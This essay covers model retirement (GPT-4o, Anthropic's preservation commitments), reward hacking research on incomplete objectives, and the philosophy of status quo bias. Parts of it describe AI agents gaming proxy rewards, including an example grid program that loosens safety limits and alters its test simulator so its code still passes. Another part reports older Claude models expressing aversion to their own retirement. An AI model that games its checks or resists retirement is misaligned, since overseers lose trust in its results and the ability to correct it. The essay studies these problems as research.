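OpenAI has said it will be clear about what is changing and when, and will give advance notice before it retires models from the API. It has not met the campaigners' main demands. About 30 people held a vigil with hundreds of paper cranes outside its San Francisco headquarters on 28 February 2026. In July a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group asked OpenAI to publish the *weights* of GPT-4o's March 2025 version, or at least promise not to delete them. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. By October, according to ITHome, a petition to keep the model had 23,930 signatures and OpenAI had not replied to the coalition.

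Publishing the weights would give users lasting access without requiring OpenAI to keep running the model. The coalition points out that OpenAI's safety report rated GPT-4o a low risk for cyberattacks, biological weapons and acting autonomously. But those ratings do not cover emotional dependence, and people could run a published copy without the system that switches users to another model in a crisis.

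Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went further in its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025), promising to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It listed "costs to users who value specific models" among the disadvantages of retiring models, even when the replacements are more capable. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the blogger thezvi called the commitments excellent first steps, beyond anything seen at other AI companies, but wanted practical ways to keep using old models.

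Storing a model's weights doesn't help users who can't run them. Anthropic says it can't keep every model available because the cost rises roughly in line with the number of models it serves. A rule against ever retiring a model would therefore cost more with every release.

Anthropic has made one exception, for Claude Opus 3. It retired the model on 5 January 2026, but paid subscribers can still use it, and programmers can request API access. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that many users and researchers found the model's character especially appealing. Anthropic does not promise to do the same for other models. It normally guarantees 60 days' notice, according to AI Central's *Nothing Lasts Forever* (2026), and it retired Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2026, a year after releasing it. Sixty days is four times the notice ChatGPT's users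 got for GPT-4o's final retirement, but new models now come out so quickly that people have less time to get used to each one.

Anthropic also interviews models before it retires them. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was generally neutral about its retirement but asked for more support for people who had come to value particular models, and Anthropic published a guidance page for them. The company records such requests but does not commit to acting on them. In *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, an unfinished essay for the research group Anima Labs, Starlight (2026) argues that this does not go far enough. Her evidence is that many older Claude models express a strong aversion to their own retirement, while newer ones express less. If those answers reflected real interests, the models would be stakeholders too. Anthropic calls that possibility the most speculative of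 its reasons for caution and warns that a model's answers can depend on the context of the interview.

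## Why optimising harder can destroy what the objective omits

Baseball clubs got very good at winning, and Boston's planners found a timetable that was much better by their own criteria. The calculations were sound in both cases, but people still lost something they valued. A two-variable model shows how this can happen. Economists and AI researchers have worked out more general versions of the argument, which also help show when an omission is harmless.

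### A two-variable example

An institution has some amount of efficiency, t, and some amount of heritage, h. Neither can fall below zero. Both take money and attention, which are limited, so that

t² + h² ≤ 1

People value the two equally, so the institution is worth t + h. It starts with t = 0.5 and h = 0.8, which makes it worth 1.3.

A planner who measures only efficiency makes t as large as possible. The table shows the institution as t increases, assuming the planner uses up idle resources first and cuts heritage only when necessary.

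| Stage | Efficiency, t | Heritage, h | Worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.30 |
| No idle resources left | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.40 |
| Highest worth | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| Back to the starting worth | 0.93 | 0.37 | 1.30 |
| Highest efficiency | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Efficiency can rise at first without any loss of heritage, because the institution was not using all its resources (0.5² + 0.8² is only 0.89). After that, each gain in efficiency reduces heritage. The loss is smaller than the gain at first, but it grows with each equal step. Just past t = 0.6, raising efficiency by 0.01 lowers heritage by about 0.008, while raising it from 0.99 to 1.00 lowers heritage by 0.14. A planner who looks only at t sees steady progress, because efficiency rises at every stage.

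If the planner has to keep heritage at 0.8, efficiency stops at 0.6 and the institution is worth 1.4, almost the best possible. The planner only needs to know how much heritage there was at the start, not what it is worth.

Whether the harm occurs depends on where the institution starts and how much people value heritage. An institution that started at t = 0.3 and h = 0.4 would also end up with full efficiency and no heritage, but its worth would rise from 0.7 to 1.0. The original institution would gain too if people valued heritage only a fifth as much as efficiency, since its worth would rise from 0.66 to 1.0.

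### The incomplete-objective theorem

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a more general version. A person cares about several attributes of the world, and a robot acts on an objective that mentions only some of them. They make four main assumptions:

- The person always prefers more of any attribute, and her utility changes smoothly, without jumps.
- More of any attribute always uses up more of a limited resource.
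- Each attribute has a floor below which it can't fall.
- The robot keeps going until its objective is as high as it can get.

Their first result is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute the objective omits ends up at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, spend the freed resources on an attribute in its objective and get a higher score, so the state would not be final.

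This may be tolerable if the floors are high. The second result shows when it isn't, assuming that, for any level of utility, the possible states that reach that level form a bounded set. Loosely, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Then, for any level of utility we choose, the robot will eventually take the person below it if the floor of an unmentioned attribute is low enough.

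The proof resembles the first one. Among all possible states worth at least some level u, one has the highest robot score, because the set of these states is bounded and includes its edges. Slightly lowering an unmentioned attribute of that state and raising a mentioned one gives another possible state with a higher score. The new state must be worth less than u, because it scores higher than any state in the set. A robot that pushes its score towards the maximum must eventually exceed the highest score in the set, and every state with a score above that is worth less than u.

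The two-variable model illustrates the first result fully but the second only in part. Heritage falls to zero but can't go lower, so the institution never falls below 1.0. The theorem's most alarming conclusion therefore applies to things that can get much worse. A sports rivalry can get only so much worse, because at worst it ends.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe when to expect the problem. They define an attribute's *sensitivity* as the extra utility from a small increase in it, divided by the extra resources the increase uses. Under some further technical conditions, the problem arises when sensitivity falls towards zero as the attribute grows. In the two-variable model, the sensitivities are 1/(2t) for efficiency and 1/(2h) for heritage. At the start they are 1.0 and 0.63, so efficiency is the better investment. When t reaches 0.93, they are 0.54 and 1.34, so heritage is the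 better investment, but the planner is still investing in efficiency.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a website that recommends content. It has four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the community's well-being. Utility is the sum of the four attributes, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Utility is highest, at 20, when each attribute is 5. If the designers maximise the sum of revenue and engagement, these two rise to about 7.1 each and the others fall to zero, giving a utility of about 14.1. The researchers tried all six pairs of attributes as the objective, and each one eventually left utility lower than at the start.

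### Two ways out

One solution is to stop the robot from changing the attributes that its objective leaves out. Every gain in the objective is then a real gain, as when the planner kept heritage at 0.8. But nobody has a full list of those attributes; if the designers had one, they could have put the attributes in the objective. Some researchers therefore try to limit how much a robot changes the world overall, much as Brixius capped the number of teams that could change divisions, but such a limit doesn't distinguish the changes that matter from those that don't.

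The other solution is to let the person change the objective, or switch the robot off, at regular intervals. But before the first review, a careless robot could destroy much of an unmentioned attribute for a tiny gain, so the person can be sure of avoiding a loss only by switching it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the robot is efficient, meaning that it lowers an unmentioned attribute only to free resources for a mentioned one. If the objective then names the attributes with the highest sensitivities, and the person revises it as those sensitivities change, small steps always make her better off.

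In the two-variable model, she would let the planner raise efficiency until t = 0.71, where the two sensitivities are equal, and then stop it. The institution would be worth 1.41, slightly more than if heritage had stayed at 0.8. But this works only if she knows at each review how much she cares about heritage, and if the planner changes things slowly enough for her to react. Boston's plan would have changed most schools' hours all at once. Baseball changed slowly, but the league waited about 20 years to revise the rules.

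### Strong incentives and unmeasured work

Economists had already reached a similar conclusion about employees. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom consider an employee with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. A bonus for a measured task encourages the employee to put more effort into it. If that effort makes the other tasks more tiring, the employee will do less of them.

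Their starkest case is an employee who would do a moderate amount of work without any bonus and who cares only about total effort, not how it is divided between two tasks. Even a small bonus for one task then gives the employee a reason to abandon the other. If the employer needs both tasks done, the best contract is a fixed salary with no bonus.

An invented example shows a milder version. A teacher puts effort a into preparing pupils for tests and effort b into encouraging their curiosity. She gets 3 units of satisfaction from each unit of effort on either task, and a bonus of w for each unit of test preparation. Her effort costs her

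½a² + ½b² + k·a·b

where k shows how the tasks affect each other. If k is positive, work on one makes the other harder. The teacher chooses a and b to maximise (3 + w)·a + 3·b minus this cost, which gives

b = (3·(1 − k) − k·w) / (1 − k²)

as long as the result isn't negative.

| How the tasks interact | No bonus: tests, curiosity | Bonus of 3: tests, curiosity |
|---|---|---|
| They compete (k = 0.5) | 2, 2 | 6, 0 |
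| They are independent (k = 0) | 3, 3 | 6, 3 |
| They help each other (k = −0.5) | 6, 6 | 10, 8 |

When the tasks compete, a bonus of 1 reduces the effort on curiosity from 2 to 1.3, and a bonus of 3 reduces it to zero. An employer who can't measure curiosity can therefore protect it by weakening the incentive for test scores. The employment-office interviewers whom Ridgway described faced the same kind of choice, because finding someone a job left them less time for the next interview.

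### When a proxy can't be exploited

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask whether designers can tell in advance that a proxy is safe to maximise. They call a proxy *hackable* if there are two *policies* (rules for what to do in each situation) where one scores higher on the proxy but the other is truly better. If no such pair exists, improving the proxy score can never make things worse.

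Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1 point. If the robot's reward counts only the attic and the bedroom, the omission is safe, because a set of clean rooms with a higher reward is never worth less to the owner than one with a lower reward. If the reward counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer the latter. They suggest as a rough guide that an omission is safe when everything left out matters less in total than any single thing included.

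Rounding off values can also make a reward favour the worse outcome. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a reward of 1 point for each never ranks a less valuable set of rooms above a more valuable one. If the kitchen is worth 3, the same reward ranks the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen alone, although they are worth only 2.5.

These examples involve a short list of options. When the robot can also choose at random between actions, Skalse and colleagues prove that a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy as the true reward does, or if one of the two gives every policy the same score. The proof is easiest for a robot that can toss a weighted coin at the start and then follow either the best policy or the worst one throughout. Suppose the best policy scores 1 on both measures, the worst scores 0 on both, and a third scores 0.8 on the proxy but only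 0.4 on the true reward. A robot that follows the best policy with probability 0.6 and the worst otherwise averages 0.6 on both measures. The coin toss therefore has a higher true reward than the third policy but a lower proxy score, so the proxy is hackable. The same argument works whenever a policy's two scores differ.

Considering only policies that already do well on the proxy, or that involve very little randomness, doesn't help. But with a finite list of policies, there is always a safe proxy that differs from the true reward and isn't trivial. This applies to a council choosing between three bus routes and to a league choosing between maps, even billions of them. However, the theorem doesn't show that the proxy they already have is safe. If people value the market-square stop at more than five minutes of travel, average journey time ranks the old route and the ring road in the wrong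 order.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that this standard is strict. One misranked pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, even if the agent would never find either one. They mention that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change, so it hardly matters that its reward for doing so would be too low.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) sets out a looser definition, by Laidlaw and colleagues, that is closer to what an institution needs to know. Under this definition, a proxy that is correlated with the true reward is hackable if maximising it leaves things worse than some reference policy would. For an institution, a natural reference is the present arrangement. The planner in the two-variable model leaves things worse than this reference when the institution starts at 1.3 and ends at 1.0, but not when it starts at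 0.7.

### More capable agents, lower true reward

A hackable proxy may never cause harm in practice. Pan and colleagues tested how often such proxies do by making their simulated agents more capable while keeping the faulty rewards the same. They did this mainly by enlarging the agents' neural networks, and in some cases the largest network was 10,000 times the size of the smallest. Larger networks usually earned more proxy reward, even where the true reward fell.

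In four of the five harmful cases, the true reward fell abruptly. In the highway simulation, for instance, only networks above a certain size stopped the merging car. Pan and colleagues call such a change a *phase transition* and warn that nobody could have predicted it by extending the earlier trend. In the fifth case, a program gave insulin to simulated diabetics and ignored the cost of treatment, and the true reward fell gradually.

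They also varied other kinds of capability. In an Atari game, longer training at first raised both rewards and then lowered the true one. They also let the traffic program control acceleration more finely and gave the epidemic program more test results. Both changes reduced the true reward, though only slightly in the epidemic, but left the proxy reward about the same, so anyone monitoring only the proxy would have missed the decline.

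Most of the faulty rewards were strongly and positively correlated with the true ones, but the two-variable model suggests why that offers little protection. Efficiency and total worth rise together between t = 0.5 and t = 0.71, so a planner with data only from that range would conclude that efficiency was an excellent proxy.

Pan and colleagues chose the faults deliberately and wrote the "true" rewards themselves, so their five harmful cases out of nine are not an estimate of how often real objectives fail. The more useful finding is that the same objective can be harmless with one optimiser and harmful with a better one. An institution could therefore make a harmless objective harmful by upgrading its software, without changing the formula.

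### How much would a safe objective have to specify?

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) extends the argument to very capable AI. It studies objectives that the designer fixes in advance and that score outcomes, not actions. In one example, a program maintains the software of an electricity grid, and its score improves with fewer outages and with passing simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the program loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. The designer could forbid both tricks after discovering them, but Marklund and colleagues argue there are too many possible tricks to list.

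They define catastrophe by comparison with two kinds of ignorance. A humanoid robot that moves at random will fall over and lie there, which is useless but does little damage. A superintelligent robot that pursues a randomly chosen goal might rearrange the world to achieve it. An outcome counts as catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold x, somewhere between these two levels. To stay above the threshold, the objective must contain at least this many bits of information about what the designer wants:

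(1/p) · [x·log₂(x/q) + (1 − x)·log₂((1 − x)/(1 − q))]

Here q is the average value that results from pursuing a random goal, plus half a standard deviation. The expression in brackets grows as good outcomes become rarer. The probability that a capable agent could bring about the most achievable outcome if it tried is p. Describing one good outcome achieves little if the agent can't reach it, so the designer needs a list of alternatives, which gets longer as p gets smaller.

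With x = 0.5, q = 0.01 and p = one in a million, the answer is about 2.3 million bits, or 0.3 megabytes, which is less than many photographs. But Marklund and colleagues suggest that it might take terabytes to specify one outcome for a coding program, and that the list might need millions or billions of outcomes. For the formula to give a total that large, good outcomes would have to be an almost unimaginably small share of all possible ones. This is plausible if most possible outcomes are scrambled worlds that nobody would want, but much less so for a choice between school timetables.

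The theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of any other. A second version allows groups of similar outcomes to have equal value, but knowing one group's value still doesn't help predict another's. People's preferences about institutions are usually more regular. A parent who objects to a 7:15 start will probably object to 7:20 and may well object to 7:30. The result is therefore a stronger warning about superintelligent agents than about leagues or school districts.

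Marklund and colleagues also have a more encouraging result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Under a mild condition, even a designer who can convey very little information can do better than an uninformed policy by choosing a suitable objective and limiting how hard the agent pursues it. The limit in their model is a penalty for moving away from a default policy. AI developers already use similar limits when they keep a language model close to an earlier version of itself or stop training early. In the two-variable model, a planner who stopped at any point before t = 0.93 would leave the institution better off than at the start. Such limits also reduce how much good a capable agent can do.

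### Rewarding the means and losing information

Optimisation can do harm even when the objective leaves nothing out. An earlier paper by the same three researchers, *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, shows this with three states: an ordinary state worth 0, an unpleasant intermediate step worth −1, and a goal worth a large amount, say 20. After reaching the goal, the agent returns to the ordinary state and waits an average of 15 turns for another chance. A full cycle therefore takes an average of 17 turns and earns 19 points, or about 1.1 a turn.

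Now suppose the designer rewards the intermediate step with 2 points because it leads to the goal. The full cycle earns 22 points in 17 turns, or about 1.3 a turn, but staying at the intermediate step earns 2 a turn, so the agent will stay there and never reach the goal. Its true reward will then be −1 a turn, the worst possible.

Something similar happened in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where an agent had to climb a ladder on its way to a key. Its learned reward gave it credit for getting close, so it stayed on the top rung indefinitely. This mistake is dangerous when the agent can reach the real goal only rarely but can repeat the intermediate step any number of times. The theorem covers only the three-state example, and the researchers leave a general version for later work.

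Building an objective into a program can also discard information people would need to correct it. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, compares two ways to train a program that makes predictions. Its designers can train it to estimate probabilities accurately and let people apply their preferences afterwards, or they can build the preferences into the training, for example by penalising missed cases more than false alarms. Under the conditions he sets out, the second method can give nearly the same score to a likely case and an unlikely one, so that nobody can separate them later by moving the threshold. Gans therefore recommends keeping preferences out of training when objectives may change, as they do when an institution discovers late that it has left something out. He makes an exception for users who would struggle to act on detailed probabilities.

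### When an omission is harmless

The omitted feature may not compete with the measured one. In the two-variable model, optimising efficiency would not harm heritage if the two drew on separate resources. Hockey comes close to this, because keeping old rivals together adds almost no travel, but a program that ignores rivalries will still break one up to save a trivial amount of travel. Omitting a feature can therefore be harmful even when competition is weak, though a constraint that protects the feature would then sacrifice little of the measured objective.

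The omitted feature may also improve along with the measured one. One of Pan and colleagues' experiments rewarded networks for keeping a plane in the air while shooting as little as possible, and used the game's ordinary score as the true measure. Larger networks steered better, survived longer and scored more points for passing checkpoints, so both measures rose. Baseball's pitch clock also improved both when it shortened games and brought back a pace that older fans remembered. But the two may rise together only up to a point.

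A weak optimiser may not optimise an objective far enough to do harm. Baseball clubs had always tried to win, and for most of the sport's history this made the game worth watching. Trying to win became a problem after clubs hired statisticians, although the objective had not changed. A long record of harmless results is therefore poor evidence that an objective will remain harmless once the methods improve.

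Finally, someone may be able to veto the result. The hockey players' union could block the league's new divisions, while ChatGPT's users could only protest after GPT-4o had gone. Like the off switch in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a veto can prevent a loss but also gives up any gains, as when Boston's teenagers kept their early starts. It also depends on people seeing the loss in time. Boston's parents saw their children's new hours nine months before the change, but baseball changed a little every season, so its fans never had a similar chance to see the loss coming.

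## Is resistance to change a value or a bias?

In the two-variable model, optimising efficiency did harm only because people valued the heritage it used up. If they had wanted to keep the heritage merely because it was already there, the planner would have had a good reason to overrule them. Experiments show that people often favour the present arrangement even when it has no other advantage. Some philosophers reply that favouring what already exists can be reasonable if it is valuable.

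### Experiments on the status quo

In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) gave 486 students, most of them in the first year of a business degree, a questionnaire about imaginary decisions. In one version of a question, the student inherits money from a great-uncle and can invest it in a moderate-risk company, a high-risk company, treasury bills or municipal bonds. In the other versions, the great-uncle had already put much of the money into one of the four, and switching would cost almost nothing in tax and fees. Each student saw only one version, so any difference between the groups had to come from chance or from which option was already in place.

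When the money was already in municipal bonds, 47% of the students chose them, compared with 32% in the neutral version and 21% when the money was in something else. In a question about choosing a colour, the shares choosing red in the same three situations were 53%, 22% and 15%. Some of these groups had fewer than 20 students, but 46 of 66 such comparisons came out in exactly this order.

If a share p of people choose an option in the neutral version, the results roughly fit two formulas:

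share choosing it when it is the status quo = 0.17 + 0.83·p

share choosing it when another option is the status quo = 0.83·p

If two options are equally popular and one is already in place, about 59% of people will therefore choose that one and 41% the other. Unpopular options gain the most from being the status quo. An option that 10% of people would choose from scratch is chosen by 25% when it is already in place, while one that 90% would choose rises only to 92%. So the bias matters most when people have no strong preference.

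The students' choices had no real consequences, and nobody paid them for choosing well. But the main result has held up. In *Revisiting status quo bias*, Xiao, Lam and colleagues repeated four of the questions with two groups of just over 300 Americans recruited online and found strong support for the bias in three of the four.

In another question, students played the head of a consulting firm. Some started in an old building and said how much extra rent they would pay to move to a better-placed new one. Others started in the new building and said how large a rent cut they would need to move to the old one. The landlord covered the moving costs in both cases. On a comparable basis, the new building was worth about 10% of the rent to students who started in the old one and 22% to those who already had it. A council may likewise get a much larger figure if it asks residents how much compensation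 they would need for losing their bus stop than if it asks what they would pay to gain one.

Samuelson and Zeckhauser also studied real decisions, including the health plan choices of 9,185 Harvard employees. Only about 3% switched plans in a typical year. Among employees aged 42 to 51, the long-established Blue Cross plan covered 43% of those who had joined before 1980 and 23% of those who had joined more recently. But some of the plan's long-standing members may have been keeping a doctor they trusted. When Blue Cross introduced a cheaper plan that still let members choose their own doctor, 466 of its members moved to it within a year. Those members were willing to change their insurance, but not if they might lose their doctor.

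The psychologists Scott Eidelman and Christian Crandall found that people think better of a thing simply because it exists, and even better if it has existed for longer. In experiments they ran with colleagues, people liked a painting more when they believed it dated from 1905 rather than 2005, and the same chocolate tasted better to those who thought it had been on sale since 1937 rather than 2003. Age can be a sensible clue to quality, since bad products tend to disappear, but these people could judge the chocolate by its taste.

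This finding is awkward for defenders of tradition, who value things partly for their history. Still, while it is a mistake to think that an old chocolate tastes better, someone can care that their grandmother bought the same kind without believing anything about its taste.

Samuelson and Zeckhauser describe a small West German town that the government had to move in order to mine the coal beneath it. Planners suggested scores of layouts for the new site, and the townspeople picked one extraordinarily like the winding streets they were leaving. Samuelson and Zeckhauser treat this as status quo bias, because the old layout had grown up over centuries without a plan and probably suited modern life badly. But the choice could also reflect something the townspeople valued, since they were about to lose every building they knew and the street plan was one of the few things they could keep.

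### Turning the proposal round

Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, offer a way to detect the bias in an argument. They devised it to answer people who think that raising human intelligence would have bad consequences, but it applies to any quantity that can go up or down. The *reversal test* has five steps:

1. Someone claims that raising the quantity would make things worse overall.
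2. The same person thinks that lowering it would also make things worse.
3. The present level must then be a *local optimum*, better than the levels just above and below it.
4. Few of the possible levels are local optima, so it would be a surprising coincidence if the present one were.
5. The person therefore has to explain why it is. Without a good explanation, we should suspect status quo bias.

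The test shifts the burden of proof but doesn't show that the objector is wrong. Bostrom and Ord discuss several reasons the objector could be right. Some process may have pushed the quantity to its best level, as evolution probably did with the size of the human heart. The drawbacks of switching may outweigh the benefits, which could justify keeping the United States' current units of measurement even if metric ones are better. Or the change may risk a large loss for a small gain.

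Football's limit on substitutions is a good test case. In 2020 IFAB let competitions raise the limit from three substitutions per team to five, to protect players during the pandemic. According to *New rules, old habits* (Ricou, 2026), English Premier League clubs voted three times that year against allowing five, partly because some feared it would help clubs with deeper squads.

To apply the reversal test, we ask those clubs whether a limit of two would be better than three. By their own argument it should be, since it would further reduce the advantage of a deep squad. A club that said yes would pass the test. A club that rejected both two and five might reply that substitutions rest tired players as well as favouring rich clubs, so the best limit lies somewhere in the middle. That is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why the best limit should be exactly three. The club could also say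 that it had already built its squad for the old limit, a transition cost that would justify waiting a season or two.

Bostrom and Ord have a second version, the *double reversal test*, for people who give such explanations:

1. Someone thinks that both raising and lowering a quantity would be bad.
2. Suppose that an outside force is about to lower it. Would it be good to step in and keep it where it is?
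3. If so, suppose that the force later goes away, so that the earlier intervention now leaves the quantity higher than it was at the start. Would it be good to undo the intervention?
4. If not, the higher level must be acceptable after all, and there is a strong case for raising the quantity even if the outside force had never appeared.

In their example, a poison in the water supply slightly damages everyone's brain, and people take a permanent gene therapy to make up for it. Years later the poison is about to disappear, which will leave everyone cleverer than before. Hardly anyone would want to add more poison to prevent this. That judgement already accounts for transition costs and risks, so the objector can't appeal to them again.

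Football has come close to running this test, with players' freshness late in a match as the quantity. The pandemic compressed the fixture list, which threatened to leave players more tired, and the extra substitutions were meant to offset that. In 2022 IFAB made five substitutions permanent instead of going back to three. This is only modest evidence for the higher limit, because many leagues had used five for about two years by then, and the same bias that had protected the old limit may have begun to favour the new one.

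Both tests need a quantity with a range of possible values, and they work best for small changes. A parent at Boston's Mendell school who rejected a 1:55 finish would presumably also have rejected 6:25, which is equally far from the existing 4:10. Rejecting both wouldn't suggest bias, because the best time plausibly lies somewhere in the four and a half hours between them. The tests are also little help with an all-or-nothing question, such as whether to end a rivalry, because ending it has no obvious opposite.

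### Reasons to keep what exists

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen was left-wing but defended a conservative attitude to valuable things. *Rescuing conservatism* (Cohen, 2011) describes this attitude as a bias in favour of keeping something valuable even when something more valuable could replace it. Cohen gives three grounds for it. We can value a thing as the particular thing it is, not only for the amount of value it contains, and we can value it because of our own relationship to it. We should also accept some things as given, because not everything is there for us to reshape.

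The bias has limits. Bader (2013), in a review of *Finding Oneself in the Other*, the book that contains Cohen's essay, puts it as a rule. If the existing thing has value x and its replacement would have value y, replace it only if

y − x > Δ

where Δ is the extra weight that the existing thing gets. If x is 10 and Δ is 2, a replacement worth 11 is not good enough, but one worth 13 is. Unlike a transition cost, Δ doesn't disappear if somebody pays for the move. Cohen admitted that this makes conservatism "an expensive taste", because it gives up some value to keep things that have value.

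The philosopher Samuel Scheffler adds reasons that apply specifically to traditions. A tradition can store experience and judgement that no single person has. It also connects people to those who came before them and those who will come after, which gives them a place in time somewhat as a home gives them a place in the world. *Conservatism and Justified Attachment* (Quigley, 2024) summarises Scheffler's later work, in which he argues that wanting to preserve a thing is part of what it means to value it. It would be odd for a pensioner to say that she treasured the market-day bus but wouldn't mind if the council replaced it with something slightly better.

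*Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* (Nebel, 2015) uses Cohen's idea to argue that favouring the status quo is sometimes fully rational. It begins with New Coke, the sweeter drink that replaced classic Coca-Cola in 1985. In blind tastings, even loyal customers had preferred it by a large margin, but by the time Samuelson and Zeckhauser were writing, the restored original was outselling it three to one. They call the launch a failure to recognise status quo bias. Nebel replies that if rationality depends only on a person's own attitudes, it is hard to see what is irrational about preferring a familiar drink. If rationality also requires people to respond to what is really valuable, a bias towards valuable things that already exist may be the right response.

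This conservatism can survive the reversal test because, on this view, it is no coincidence that the existing option is the best one. Suppose a club's supporters reject both a larger stadium and a smaller one. If they love the ground where they saw their first matches, either replacement would destroy it. The existing ground is best for them partly because it is the one that exists. If the club had built a different ground a century ago, they would now defend that one.

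This answer works only if people care about the particular thing. Supporters may love an old stadium or a yearly match against a neighbour, but hardly anyone is attached to a limit of three substitutions, so opponents of extra substitutions can't use this answer. Some of GPT-4o's users could appeal to Cohen's second ground, because they valued their own relationship with that model. Opposition to baseball's pitch clock mostly faded, which suggests that people had little attachment of this kind to the game without it.

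### Accidents and injustices

A conservatism that protects whatever exists may seem arbitrary. The NFL's owners once chose a set of divisions at random, and a later generation defended them as historic rivalries. Cohen could accept this arbitrariness, since friendships also begin by chance. Bader raises the harder problem that the replacement, once it exists, will deserve the same extra weight. In the example above, the existing thing is worth 12 with its bonus and the replacement 11 without one. After the switch, the replacement gains the bonus and is worth 13, so we would have to oppose the change beforehand and welcome it afterwards.

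The bonus can also lock in a mistake. Suppose a league's present arrangement is worth 10, a modest reform 11.5 and a better one 13, and whichever is in place gets a bonus of 2. A change is then justified only if it gains more than 2. The league should adopt the better reform, which gains 3, and reject the modest one, which gains only 1.5. But if the league adopts the modest reform by mistake, it should then keep that reform, because moving to the better one would also gain only 1.5.

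Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, notes that many of Cohen's examples don't require a special bonus for existing things. We can instead count historical significance as one of the things that make an outcome good. This also helps with Bader's problem, because a new rivalry exists from its first match but takes a hundred years to acquire a century of history. A planner can then include history as an ordinary term in the formula, like c·M in the bus example.

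It is hard to tell whether existence matters apart from history and attachment. In *Conservatism Reconsidered* (2021), O'Brien compares two imaginary histories of the universe, each without a beginning or an end. In the first, a valuable thing has always existed until something destroys it at a certain moment. In the second, the same thing comes into being at that moment and lasts forever. Anyone who prefers the second history, even with no personal stake in it, seems to share Cohen's attitude. Quigley accepts that some people have this intuition, but doubts it is strong enough to explain why nearly everyone is loyal to what they have.

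Quigley bases the conservative attitude on attachment instead. People become attached to the things that make up their lives, including fairly ordinary ones, and it hurts to lose them. He thinks this disposition is worth having in moderation, because someone always ready to trade what they have for something slightly better, even a spouse, will never be content. His account also explains why people may want a lost thing back. Cohen accepted that, on his own view, people would have reason to protect the replacement as soon as it existed, even if the original could be restored the next day. On Quigley's view, people have reason to restore the original while they are still attached to it, and that reason weakens as their attachment fades.

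The more serious worry is that conservatism protects injustice. Cohen's version doesn't do so directly, since it applies only to things that have value. But an institution can be good for some people and bad for others. Boston's old school timetable, for instance, suited many families but gave black students more than their share of the early starts. Bushnell (2022), in a doctoral thesis on conservatism, argues that people value the same institutions differently because their ways of life conflict, so no general case for the status quo can hold for everyone.

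Also, people can become attached only to things they have had. A family can love the school hours it has had for ten years, but a teenager can't be attached to a later start she has never had. A planner who counts only attachments will therefore nearly always favour people who already have a good arrangement.

### Does opposition last?

A trial in Stockholm shows how opinion can shift once a change is in place. From January to July 2006, the city charged drivers to enter or leave its centre, and traffic in and out fell by about a fifth. Residents voted that September on whether to keep the charge, and it became permanent in 2007.

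Public support for the charge rose from about 36% of residents in the autumn before the trial to about 52% during it, according to surveys that the transport researchers Maria Börjesson and Jonas Eliasson collected with colleagues. In the referendum, about 53% of valid votes in the city were in favour. By 2011 support had reached roughly 70%.

The obvious explanation is that people saw the benefits. Queues shrank, and many drivers may have found they paid less often than they had feared. If so, they first opposed the charge because of a bad forecast, which the trial corrected. But people may also have got used to the charge, so that the bias against change, which had once worked against it, now favoured keeping it. Or opponents may have given up once the main parties agreed to keep it.

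Gothenburg introduced a charge in 2013, and support rose there too. Börjesson, Eliasson and a colleague surveyed residents before and after to find out why. They concluded that status quo bias explained most of the rise, and that changes in people's beliefs and in the benefits they experienced explained much less. If the same is true of Stockholm, the 70% is no better as evidence for the charge than the 36% was as evidence against it. The case for the charge would then have to rest on measured effects such as traffic and journey times.

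The Stockholm figures also leave out some of the people affected. Several surrounding municipalities held their own votes, and most rejected the charge. Many of their residents paid the charge to drive into the city but lived outside the area with quieter streets.

Behaviour that stays the same can be just as misleading. Ricou studied 101 leagues in seven team sports to see whether each league kept its own way of using the rules after they changed. Under football's old limit, teams used all three substitutions in 76% of cases in Scotland and 95% in Portugal. After the limit rose to five, teams everywhere made more substitutions, but the order of the 14 top European leagues by substitution use barely changed. The *rank correlation*, which is 1 for an identical order and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.89. Under the old limit, it had been between 0.80 and 0.87 from one ordinary season to the next.

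The order weakened over time, with the correlation falling to 0.60 by the 2025/26 season. In other sports, leagues kept their order in only four of eight tests, though most of these tests covered so few leagues that they could have missed a real pattern. The study is also a preprint by a single researcher, who made many of the football comparisons after he had read the data.

Ricou uses the word "habits" for these patterns to describe only what teams do. He checked whether money, squad rotation, the quality of the substitutes or player absences could explain the order, and found no clear answer. Coaches who changed clubs kept a little of their old pattern, about four substitutions a season. Scottish coaches may prefer to leave their teams unchanged, or they may copy each other without thinking. If IFAB had asked them to defend their lower number of substitutions, some might have had no reason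 to give.

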